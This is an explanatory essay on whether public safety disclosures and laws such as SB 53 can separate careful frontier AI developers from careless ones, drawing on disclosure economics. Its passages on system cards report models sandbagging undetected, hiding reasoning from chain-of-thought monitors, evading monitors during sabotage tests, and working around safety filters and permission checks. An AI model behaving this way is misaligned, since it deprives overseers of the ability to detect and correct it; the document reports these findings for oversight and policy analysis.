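# Can public transparency tell responsible AI developers from irresponsible ones? The evidence and its limits

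## What counts as responsible AI development, and what do developers publish about it?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Since 2023 they have published a growing number of safety documents: policies on how they will test for severe risks, results of those tests, and occasional accounts of things that went wrong. They began voluntarily, but some disclosure is now required by laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Anthropic endorsed and which took effect in January 2026. Supporters of such rules hope they will give researchers better data, give legislators earlier warning, and help outsiders tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones.

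In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, a policy proposal dated 7 July 2025, Anthropic argued that disclosure rules would set a baseline for developers and enable the public and policymakers to "distinguish between responsible and irresponsible practices".

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a two-page legal outline, lists what large developers would have to publish. Each developer would post a policy explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and serious harm from models acting against the intentions of their developers and users. The policy would name a responsible officer and describe how employees can raise concerns and how the company changes the policy. With each new model, the developer would publish a summary of its tests, the results and the safeguards. It would also publicly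 certify that it was following its policy. Intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance would be illegal. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, and companies would have 30 days to correct a violation.

Anthropic's outline lists topics but doesn't specify what makes a test good enough or how much risk is too much. The company left this out on purpose because it expected agreed safety standards to take months or years, and it thought rigid rules would age badly, since evaluation methods go out of date within months. That choice was defensible in 2025, but it leaves "responsible" undefined, and nobody can check whether disclosure identifies responsible developers without first deciding what makes a developer responsible.

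### Three meanings of "responsible"

A developer may be responsible in the sense that it keeps its own stated commitments. To check this, an outsider needs the commitments and some evidence that the developer kept them.

Responsible development may instead mean meeting a standard that applies to every developer. In that case, a developer's own promises are irrelevant, and someone else has to set the standard.

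A developer may also count as responsible because its conduct keeps actual risk low, meaning there is only a small chance that its models contribute to a catastrophe, whatever its documents contain. This is what most people ultimately care about, and it is by far the hardest to observe.

A developer can publish only true statements and keep its commitments without acting responsibly. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, publishes a policy promising to ask each model 100 multiple-choice questions about virology before release, and to add a filter that blocks dangerous biology answers if the model gets more than 90 right. Its new model gets 84, so the policy doesn't require a filter. Larkfield publishes the score, certifies that it followed its policy and releases the model with no filter.

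Suppose the other developers have agreed on a harder test, in which biologists work with the model for several days and an outside organisation grades the results. Larkfield never ran it, so it misses the common standard. Suppose also that 12 of the 16 lost marks were for questions the model could have answered but refused to. Within a week of release, people find a way around the refusals and have an assistant that would score 96, with no filter, so the release has raised the actual risk. Larkfield could probably still have complied with the July 2025 proposal. An attorney general might argue that a quiz is not a serious assessment of catastrophic risk, but Larkfield would not have broken the ban on false statements, because it made none.

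Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that refusals lowered performance on several biology tasks. The company therefore took those scores from an earlier version without the training that makes the model refuse. Testers use the term "elicitation" for efforts like this to draw out the most a model can do.

A developer can also be responsible in one sense and not in another. One that publishes a report on a weak model three weeks late has broken a commitment but endangered nobody. And an industry can agree on a standard so lax that dangerous models meet it.

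Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on many developers, and that if a careful one paused by itself, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under this policy, Anthropic could keep all its commitments while the world became more dangerous. The company also concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, which implies that no common standard exists yet.

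Even a developer judged by "low actual risk" can argue that its models add little to the danger that rival models already pose, an argument known as marginal risk analysis. Anthropic commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution may be small. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) objects to the underlying excuse. He argues that a company that builds something it thinks might kill everyone, on the grounds that it will do so more safely than its competitors, has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. The objection matters for any comparison of developers because a comparison can at best identify the safest of them, and that developer may still not be safe.

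Public arguments about particular companies often mix these meanings. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine complaints against Anthropic, including its heavy spending on speeding up AI research and its abandonment of unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered with his own list, which included support for California's law, aggressive filtering of biology requests and the delay of a powerful model called Mythos. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the items on Amodei's list had required considerable sacrifices from the company, but held that a developer can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires. Calvin's complaint about abandoned commitments concerns promises, while his complaint about research spending concerns actual risk, so evidence that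 settled one would not settle the other.

### Candour is something else again

A transparent developer need not be responsible in any of these senses. It can be candid and careless, or secretive and careful.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports many unfavourable findings about the company's own model. Models like Astra write out a chain of thought before they answer, and automated monitors check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI still released the model, for reasons that included better results on most of its alignment tests and a new monitoring system for outside customers.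 Readers can credit OpenAI for its candour and still not know whether the release was wise. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz praised the plain reporting in the next card in the series but was alarmed by what OpenAI had reported.

Ranking developers by how few problems they disclose would favor those that don't look for problems. Anthropic monitors how its staff use its models, and it disclosed in its September 2026 card that Mythos 5.1 had occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A developer without such monitoring would have had nothing to disclose, and its card would have looked cleaner.

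Examples of secretive but careful developers are harder to find, because the evidence of their care isn't public. Such a developer might test thoroughly, show everything to a government agency and publish one page. Outsiders could not distinguish it from a company that had done no testing.

### What developers publish

Four kinds of document make up most of the public record on severe risks. In every case the developer is the main author.

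A safety framework is a developer's policy on how it will identify, test for and reduce severe risks. The developer writes it before building any particular model and revises it from time to time. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and, by Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted somewhat similar standards within a few months. Safety frameworks are now familiar enough that METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has put a sample into the public domain, with placeholders for a developer to fill in.

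A company's framework is the standard for judging whether it kept its commitments. On its own, the framework shows only what the company promised, and the company can change the promise. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions, five of them in 2026. Anthropic also keeps a roadmap of safety goals, and in July 2026 it reworded one of them. It had planned to update the public constitution that describes how Claude should behave within 90 days of relevant internal changes. The 90 days now start when a model trained on the new text is deployed. The change may well be harmless, and Anthropic logged it publicly, but a reader checking whether the company met its goals has to know which wording applied at the time. A company may also have more than one framework. Anthropic has a separate compliance document for its legal obligations, and Calvin complained, among other things, that it is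 weaker than the voluntary policy.

Developers mostly check for themselves whether they have kept their commitments. Anthropic, for example, maintains a web page with its own account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. Its policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good.

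A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests, the results and the safeguards applied. Anthropic's September 2026 card is more than 200 pages long. The company ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside testers contributed some. A card can show whether a developer ran the tests it had promised. If several developers ran the same tests in the same way, their cards could also help readers judge them against a common standard. A card offers partial evidence of actual risk, gathered before wide release. Its contents can also change after publication. Within four weeks of publishing the Astra card, OpenAI had corrected a set of health scores, rewritten parts of the alignment discussion and added appendices on other products.

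A card also describes a model rather than the company whose responsibility is in question. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) draw on their experience with corporate sustainability reporting to argue that no single report will satisfy all readers, because some want to know about the model, some about the wider system built around it and some about the corporation. An investor or a policymaker may learn little from a benchmark score that a safety researcher finds useful.

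The risk report comes closer to describing the company, because it periodically assesses the risks from all of a developer's models, including those used only internally. Anthropic's own policy has required these reports since 2026, and the company promises one every three to six months. They contain more argument than tables of results. The February edition, *Risk Report* (2026), makes its case about sabotage by Anthropic's own models in numbered claims, starting with what earlier models and training incentives would suggest. Of the scheduled documents, risk reports bear most directly on actual risk, since the developer has to state how much risk remains after its safeguards and why it considers that acceptable. Their weakness is that the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate.

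An incident report describes an event in which a model or a safeguard failed in a way that caused or could have caused serious harm. The developer writes it after the event, not on a schedule, and often only for a regulator. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days and that the reports stay exempt from public-records laws, as they already are under state law. The proposal's definition of these incidents covers theft of or malicious tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape oversight in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

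Incidents provide evidence about actual risk that planned tests cannot. After disclosing that its models had behaved badly during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty. A lack of published incidents is much weaker evidence, because incidents may have gone unnoticed or been reported only to an agency.

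### Redaction and internal deployment

Redaction, the removal of information for security, safety or trade secrecy, is one of two features of these documents that limit what an outsider can learn from them. Some redaction is clearly justified, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would itself be dangerous. The July 2025 proposal allowed developers to redact trade secrets, confidential business information and material that would compromise public safety or the model's security, provided they briefly identified and justified each redaction. Anthropic's current policy also allows redactions for legal obligations and personal privacy, and its list of grounds is explicitly non-exhaustive.

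The same policy usefully defines a report as "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. However, company insiders and governing bodies decide whether a report meets this definition, and one that does requires outside review only if it also covers a model capable of automating AI research. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text and can object, which provides some check. Readers can at least see where a report was redacted, but not which tests the developer never ran.

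Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without public release. It matters because staff may work with a new model for some time before any system card exists, and because a model that writes code and runs experiments inside an AI company has access to valuable things. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra and monitored all its use of software tools, with staff on call to stop a run. It also required the model to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before wider internal access. Outsiders learned about these measures from the system card on release day. Anthropic's policy requires a public analysis of an unreleased model within 30 days, but only once the company has determined that the model poses risks significantly beyond those it has already analysed in public.

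### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic still wants developers to publish more, but it no longer treats disclosure alone as the right policy. In September 2026, it urged doing everything possible to narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what the public knows, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic flags AI systems' 'self-improvement'*. Amodei (2026) explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could see exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real ones, and transparency was a way to gather evidence for better laws later. By June 2026, he thought the risks had arrived. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities had upended cybersecurity, and called for compulsory outside testing and government power to block releases.

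His reason was the danger of the models. He did not argue that disclosure had failed to separate responsible developers from irresponsible ones, so the claim of July 2025 is still open. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside the essay, Anthropic notes its support for state disclosure laws and concludes that, with AI accelerating so quickly, "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

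## Why might disclosure separate responsible developers from irresponsible ones?

Economists have long studied markets in which sellers know more about their products than buyers do. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they offer one price for everything, and sellers of bad products go undetected. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the slang for a bad used car. Frontier AI developers are in much the same position. They know more about their tests, safeguards and near misses than any policymaker or customer does, and a careless developer would like to pass for a careful one.

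### Why silence can be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller with no competitors and no repeat customers could profit by keeping quiet about quality. He assumed that the seller cannot lie, that anyone can check a statement for free, and that buyers know the seller knows the truth. His example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller doesn't say how many are inside, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, a seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six. Buyers assume the lowest quality consistent with the statement, so the seller does best by telling them everything.

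Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot misreport it. Economists now call the process unravelling.

Suppose three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have a safety quality of 90, 60 and 30. Each developer's reward in customers, investment and political goodwill equals the quality readers believe it has. Readers know the three numbers but not which belongs to which developer. If all three stay silent, readers assume each has the average quality, 60. Alder can do better by publishing proof of its 90. The average of the two silent developers then falls to 45, so Birch publishes proof of its 60. Readers then know Cedar's quality is 30, even though it has published nothing.

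Now suppose that publishing costs 20. Alder still publishes, because 90 minus 20 leaves 70. Birch would get 60 minus 20, or 40, which is less than the 45 it gets by staying silent with Cedar, so it stays silent and unravelling stops after one step. Readers now underrate Birch by 15 and overrate Cedar by 15. Grossman noted that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

The outcome also depends on how suspicious readers are of silence. If they already assumed that any silent developer was a 30, Birch would publish even at a cost of 20, since 40 is better than 30. The same three companies facing the same cost can therefore end up fully separated or partly hidden.

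### Safeguards that a careless developer would not copy

Some qualities are hard to prove directly. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied employers who can observe applicants' education but not how productive they will be. He found that education can separate good workers from bad only if the good ones need less money, time or effort to get it. If everyone needs the same amount, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing from it.

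In Spence's worked example, half the workers produce 1 and the other half produce 2. An amount of education, *y*, costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. An employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold isn't worthwhile for the less productive workers if it is above 1, but it is worthwhile for the more productive ones if it is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups and confirms the employer's belief that workers who reach it are more productive.

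One possible safeguard for AI is to let an outside team attack a model before release and to delay the launch until the developer has fixed what the team finds. A careful developer expects few findings and a short delay, which might cost it 10, while a careless one expects a long delay, which might cost it 40. If readers reward the safeguard with a benefit worth 25, the careful developer gains 15 by adopting it and the careless one would lose 15, so only the careful one adopts it.

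A document that costs 2 for either developer to publish doesn't separate them. Each would gain 23 by publishing it, so both publish, and readers who notice this should stop giving the 25. A safety framework made up of general promises may be such a document.

Expense alone isn't enough either. A safeguard that costs both developers 10 attracts both, and one that costs both 40 attracts neither. If the reward rose from 25 to 50, the careless developer would also pay 40 for the safeguard, and the signal would fail. Dario Amodei defends Anthropic by pointing to commercially costly acts. This is a signalling argument, and it works only if those acts would have cost a less careful company more. They might have, since Spence counted psychological costs as well as money, and a company whose leaders actually want lower risk gives up less, on balance, when it delays a product. But a rich company can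 also bear a delay more easily than a poor one, so a delay may instead be a sign of wealth.

Signalling can be wasteful. In the example above, education does not raise productivity, and every worker would be better off if nobody got it and the employer paid everyone the average of 1.5. But a safeguard that reduces risk is useful even when nobody draws the right conclusion from it.

Grossman described a related device, the warranty, for cases where buyers can't check quality but can see a breakdown. If a careful developer has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure and a careless one has a 40 percent chance, a promise to pay 100 after any failure costs the careful developer 10 on average and the careless one 40, the same figures as for the safeguard. Buyers can rely on the warranty without understanding the engineering, but only if the seller is able to pay, and no AI company could compensate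 the victims of a true catastrophe.

### Statements anyone can make

Any developer can easily write "We take safety seriously", and outsiders can't check it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. If readers rewarded the statement, careless developers would gain by publishing it too, so readers couldn't use it to tell them from careful ones. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The claim is too vague to check, but readers might need years of medical training to follow a full account of the doctor's contribution to ulcer research. Much AI safety evidence has the same problem.

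Claims that are easy to make and hard to check can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. For example, a developer that warns its rivals about a new way of stealing model weights has little reason to invent it. Admissions are also more believable than boasts, so OpenAI's unflattering findings about Astra deserve more weight than praise would have. But a company can also benefit from a reputation for candour, or from a frightening result that makes its model look capable.

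Reputation discourages developers from lying in their disclosures, but only when someone is likely to discover the lie. The job applicants in Spence's model enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so they rely on costly signals instead. Frontier developers, however, publish for the same readers several times a year, so a developer caught lying loses credibility the next time it publishes.

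### The early case for verifiable claims

Well before today's safety frameworks, an irresponsible AI developer could make the same promises as a responsible one. In the late 2010s many companies adopted ethics principles that were non-binding and often vague about what anyone should do. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report whose many contributors included several people at OpenAI or Google, observed that outsiders could not easily judge whether a developer's actions matched its principles, and that this contributed to accusations of "ethics washing". The report compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on a system of laws, norms and engineering and pay little attention to a manufacturer's publicity about safety.

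"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposes that developers make verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. This standard is much weaker than mathematical proof but stricter than a statement of principle. For example, "an outside team spent two weeks trying to steal the weights and failed" could qualify, but "we value security" does not.

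Most of the report is about ways to produce the evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommended exercises in which testers attack a system, rewards for people who find flaws, more sharing of information about incidents, and research into how to organise and fund third-party audits. They wanted standards for audit trails (records of how a company built and used a system) and precise measurement of the computing power used in a project. They also wanted governments to pay for computing power for academic researchers, who could then check industry's claims.

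Separating good developers from bad was only part of the purpose. One question in the report is how a developer could verify that its competitors will follow best practice and not cut corners. A company that could verify this would feel less pressure to cut corners itself, even if the public never read the disclosures.

The contributors acknowledged that some important claims can't be verified. They added that verification alone would not ensure responsible development, because governments and standards bodies also have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

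### Five conditions for separation

Disclosure separates responsible developers from irresponsible ones when their claims can be verified and compared on a common scale, disclosing burdens them little, readers notice when a developer doesn't disclose, and what readers learn has consequences. Any of these five conditions can fail while the others hold, and all of them are hard to meet in frontier AI.

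**Verifiable claims.** Outsiders can check a score on a public test by rerunning the test on the released model, if they have the same settings and the developer hasn't changed the model since. They can't rerun a test on a model that exists only inside the company, or check a claim that staff looked hard for dangerous behaviour and found none. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argued in *Catastrophic Liability* that the opacity of AI development makes safety claims difficult or impossible for outsiders to assess. Giving independent assessors access, including to internal records, would make such claims easier to verify.

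Unravelling also requires readers to check that a disclosure is complete. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A developer that ran ten tests and published the best seven has not lied, but readers can draw the right conclusion from the missing three only if they know those tests exist. It would help if developers published a list of planned tests before the results came in.

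The theory also assumes that sellers know the facts they could disclose, such as how many apples are in a box. This assumption fits AI less well, because a developer that hasn't run a test has no result to hide. If readers can't tell whether a developer is hiding a result or never ran the test, the developer has a reason not to run it.

**Low disclosure cost.** In the example with three developers, Birch publishes at any cost below 15, whatever readers infer from silence. The staff time to write a system card is probably a small expense for a frontier developer. The developer could lose much more if a rival learns a training method, an attacker learns how a filter works, or a plaintiff's lawyer finds a useful admission. Standard forms and confidential review by an assessor would lower the cost.

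Readers seldom know what harm a disclosure would have done, which makes silence harder to interpret. Birch may withhold biology results because they would help someone make a weapon, while Cedar withholds its own because they are embarrassing. Readers see the same omission from both companies. Theorists are still studying the role of such disclosure costs. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) brings several standard disclosure models into one framework. It also cites work by Bonham and Hemmer suggesting that disclosure may be incomplete even without these costs, since voluntary disclosures in their work lean optimistic when the parties cannot fully commit to their agreements.

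**A common scale.** The figures 90, 60 and 30 can be compared only because all three companies are scored on the same scale. If Alder scores 90 on an easy test and Birch scores 60 on a hard one, a reader may rank them in the wrong order. A score can also depend heavily on the testers' effort, as with Larkfield's virology quiz. Shared tests with fixed rules for elicitation would provide a common scale, at least until models became too capable for them.

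In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people work through decision tasks over ten rounds, with the option of handing each decision to one of ten AI systems. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy score for each but not the quality of the data behind it. This partial disclosure still helped people avoid bad systems, by enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones, although the benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the market.

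Erlei and colleagues also tested a market full of bad systems in which participants saw both accuracy and data quality. Participants avoided the bad systems but used the good ones too little, handing over only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. The researchers chose what each label contained, rather than sellers who might have something to hide, so the experiment shows the value of comparable scores once developers are forced to produce them. It didn't test catastrophic risk.

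Even a perfect scale may not produce one ranking, because people who read about AI, unlike the buyers in Grossman's model, do not all want the same thing. Some care most about biological weapons, others about models that escape control. A high score on a hacking test may worry a policymaker but attract an investor.

In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people treat silence as bad news. One player, the sender, held private information and chose whether to show it to another, the receiver, who then had to act on a belief about it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Under the unravelling argument, receivers should have assumed the worst when senders stayed silent, but many were not sceptical enough without repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how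 receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who expected to benefit from silence withheld their information. A later paper, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, describes withholding as the senders' best response to receivers who partly ignored the link between silence and bad news.

In comparable games where players learned the truth after every round, disclosure became more complete. Readers of AI safety documents rarely get such feedback. Nobody announces a model's true level of risk a month after launch, and catastrophes will hopefully be too rare to learn from. Specialists who follow the same companies for years may become suitably suspicious, but most customers won't. A column on VoxEU, an economics policy site, concluded from the experiment that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A public table of expected disclosures, with the missing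 ones marked, could do this for AI.

Developers can also obscure bad news without withholding it. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) required senders to report a secret whole number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but let them show it either directly or as a sum of up to 20 numbers. Senders wanted receivers to guess high, and receivers wanted to guess correctly. Over time, senders tended to show 8, 9 and 10 directly and to break 1, 2 and 3 into long sums.

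Senders benefited from using long sums to hide low and middling numbers because receivers guessed too high. Receivers kept making this mistake even though players saw the true number after each round. In 2018 Jin and colleagues attributed it to overconfidence, arguing that receivers knew senders used complexity to hide bad news but overrated their own arithmetic. The journal version of *Complex Disclosure* is less definite and allows that receivers may instead have been naive about the senders' strategy. Either explanation is worrying for anyone who expects the public to read and understand a system card of more than 200 pages.

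Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, found that senders profited from vague but truthful messages because the vagueness fooled the less sophisticated receivers. When the experimenters required precise messages, receivers could interpret them more easily, but fewer types of sender disclosed.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a rational buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one reported. People who read only a developer's summary could assume the same about what it omits.

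All these models assume that the seller gains when readers think well of it. In an ordinary market, that gain comes from buyers paying more. With catastrophic AI risk, most of the people in danger aren't the developer's customers, and a customer may prefer a more capable model to a safer one. The reward of 25 therefore needs a source, such as government contracts, insurers, employees who choose where to work, or regulators who can delay a release. If nobody acts on the information, Cedar loses nothing when readers identify it.

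Courts could supply part of the incentive. Kierans and colleagues argued that voluntary safety standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not only by what was customary. They cited a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio, although tugboats commonly lacked them, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, one developer's published safeguard could become evidence that its rivals should have used it, and good records could reduce a careful developer's liability. Liability is a weaker threat for the largest harms, which could exceed any company's ability to pay. The threat could also make lawyers cautious about what a company publishes.

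### What a legal mandate changes

Once a law requires a disclosure, making it no longer sets a developer apart. When disclosure was voluntary and had a cost of 20, Alder stood out because it published. If the law compels all three developers to publish their true scores, readers must look at the scores themselves, and they learn for the first time that Birch is a 60 and Cedar a 30. A mandate improves readers' knowledge most where voluntary disclosure has stalled, but a company that is better than its reputation may still oppose it. Birch would end up with 40 after costs, compared with 45 when readers couldn't tell it from Cedar.

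Penalties for false statements can make lying unprofitable for careless developers. Suppose a lie earns such a developer 25 and the fine is 200. If regulators catch one lie in five, the average fine per lie is 40, which is more than the developer gains. If they catch only one in ten, the average is 20, and lying is still profitable. Fines therefore do little without inspectors, whistleblowers or records that could expose the lie. They also don't deter statements too vague to be false.

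If a law only requires each developer to describe how it manages risk, the result is again the document that costs everyone 2. Alder, Birch and Cedar can hire similar lawyers and file similar policies, all of them true. Alder may still volunteer its score, and readers could still learn something from the others' silence. But Birch and Cedar can now answer that they comply with the law, and some readers will accept that.

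Grossman worried about the opposite problem, too much disclosure. If a law requires sellers to disclose every material fact, a seller that fears lawsuits will release an enormous amount of information, much of it irrelevant, and buyers may be unable to judge quality from it. His example was the sale of new shares. According to Jin and colleagues, the average annual report of an American company later grew from roughly 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013. General Electric's report for 2014 was 257 pages long.

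Grossman thought such a law was unnecessary where disclosure was free, but he urged extreme caution about applying that conclusion where disclosure was costly. He also recognised that a broad duty to disclose helps buyers who don't know what to ask, as with the hidden defects of a house. Most people reading about frontier AI don't know what to ask either. The theory therefore supports a law that requires a few specific, comparable facts along with a general duty to report serious problems, though field evidence is needed to show what disclosure rules have achieved in other industries.

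The wording of a disclosure law matters because some developers would prefer not to know how their models perform on tests. If the law requires companies to publish only the test results they have, it gives them a reason to run fewer tests. Specifying the tests in the law prevents this, but someone then has to choose them and keep replacing them as models improve.

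## What do the disclosure laws require, and what do they leave to the developer?

American disclosure laws for frontier AI require a large developer to write down how it handles catastrophic risk, publish that document and follow it. They don't specify any test that the developer must run or any level of risk that it must stay below.

California passed the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. In July 2025, Senator Wiener, who sponsored both bills, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had rewritten SB 53 around the group's "trust, but verify" approach. Newsom signed it that September, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026.

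### California's SB 53, step by step

California's SB 53 determines which developers it covers by training compute and revenue, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

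The laws cover catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Fraud against thousands of separate victims, or a chatbot harming a teenager, would normally fall outside this definition.

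Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A company below the revenue threshold need only list its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

A large developer must also summarize in its report its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card can serve as the report. The law requires only summaries, so the long cards that some companies publish go well beyond it.

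Large developers must also publish the framework itself, which has to describe how they approach ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal deployment. They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

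Some of the most useful information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. A company that uses a powerful model internally for half a year before release doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it during that time, because internal use doesn't count as deployment.

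Incident reports are confidential too. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers the same kinds of event as Anthropic's June 2026 proposal. Theft of or tampering with model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

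From January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. If one company had six incidents and another had none, the report to the legislature might show six incidents, but it would not identify the company. Anonymity is a reasonable way to encourage candid reporting, but it also means that the public can't use the state's best evidence about the differences between developers to tell them apart.

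Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to compare the two versions.

The law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

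Employees could expose a false statement, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take evidence of a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or of a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows in court that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

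These are strong terms for the people they cover. But an engineer who discovers a problem outside their own job would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protection also doesn't cover telling a journalist. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

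Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the violation's severity and are capped at $1 million each. The penalties apply to large developers that fail to publish a required document, make a prohibited statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than two hours, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it much. A public finding that it broke its safety promises might deter it more.

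### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed substantially before it was signed and ended up close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

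The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and nearly the same list of topics. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and must describe "in detail" how they handle the listed topics. The largest difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law, charge large developers for the cost and write regulations. The office may consider requiring more reporting or publication, a power California's law doesn't give its Office of Emergency Services.

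Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Large developers must file basic details with the state from January 2027, but they need not publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028.

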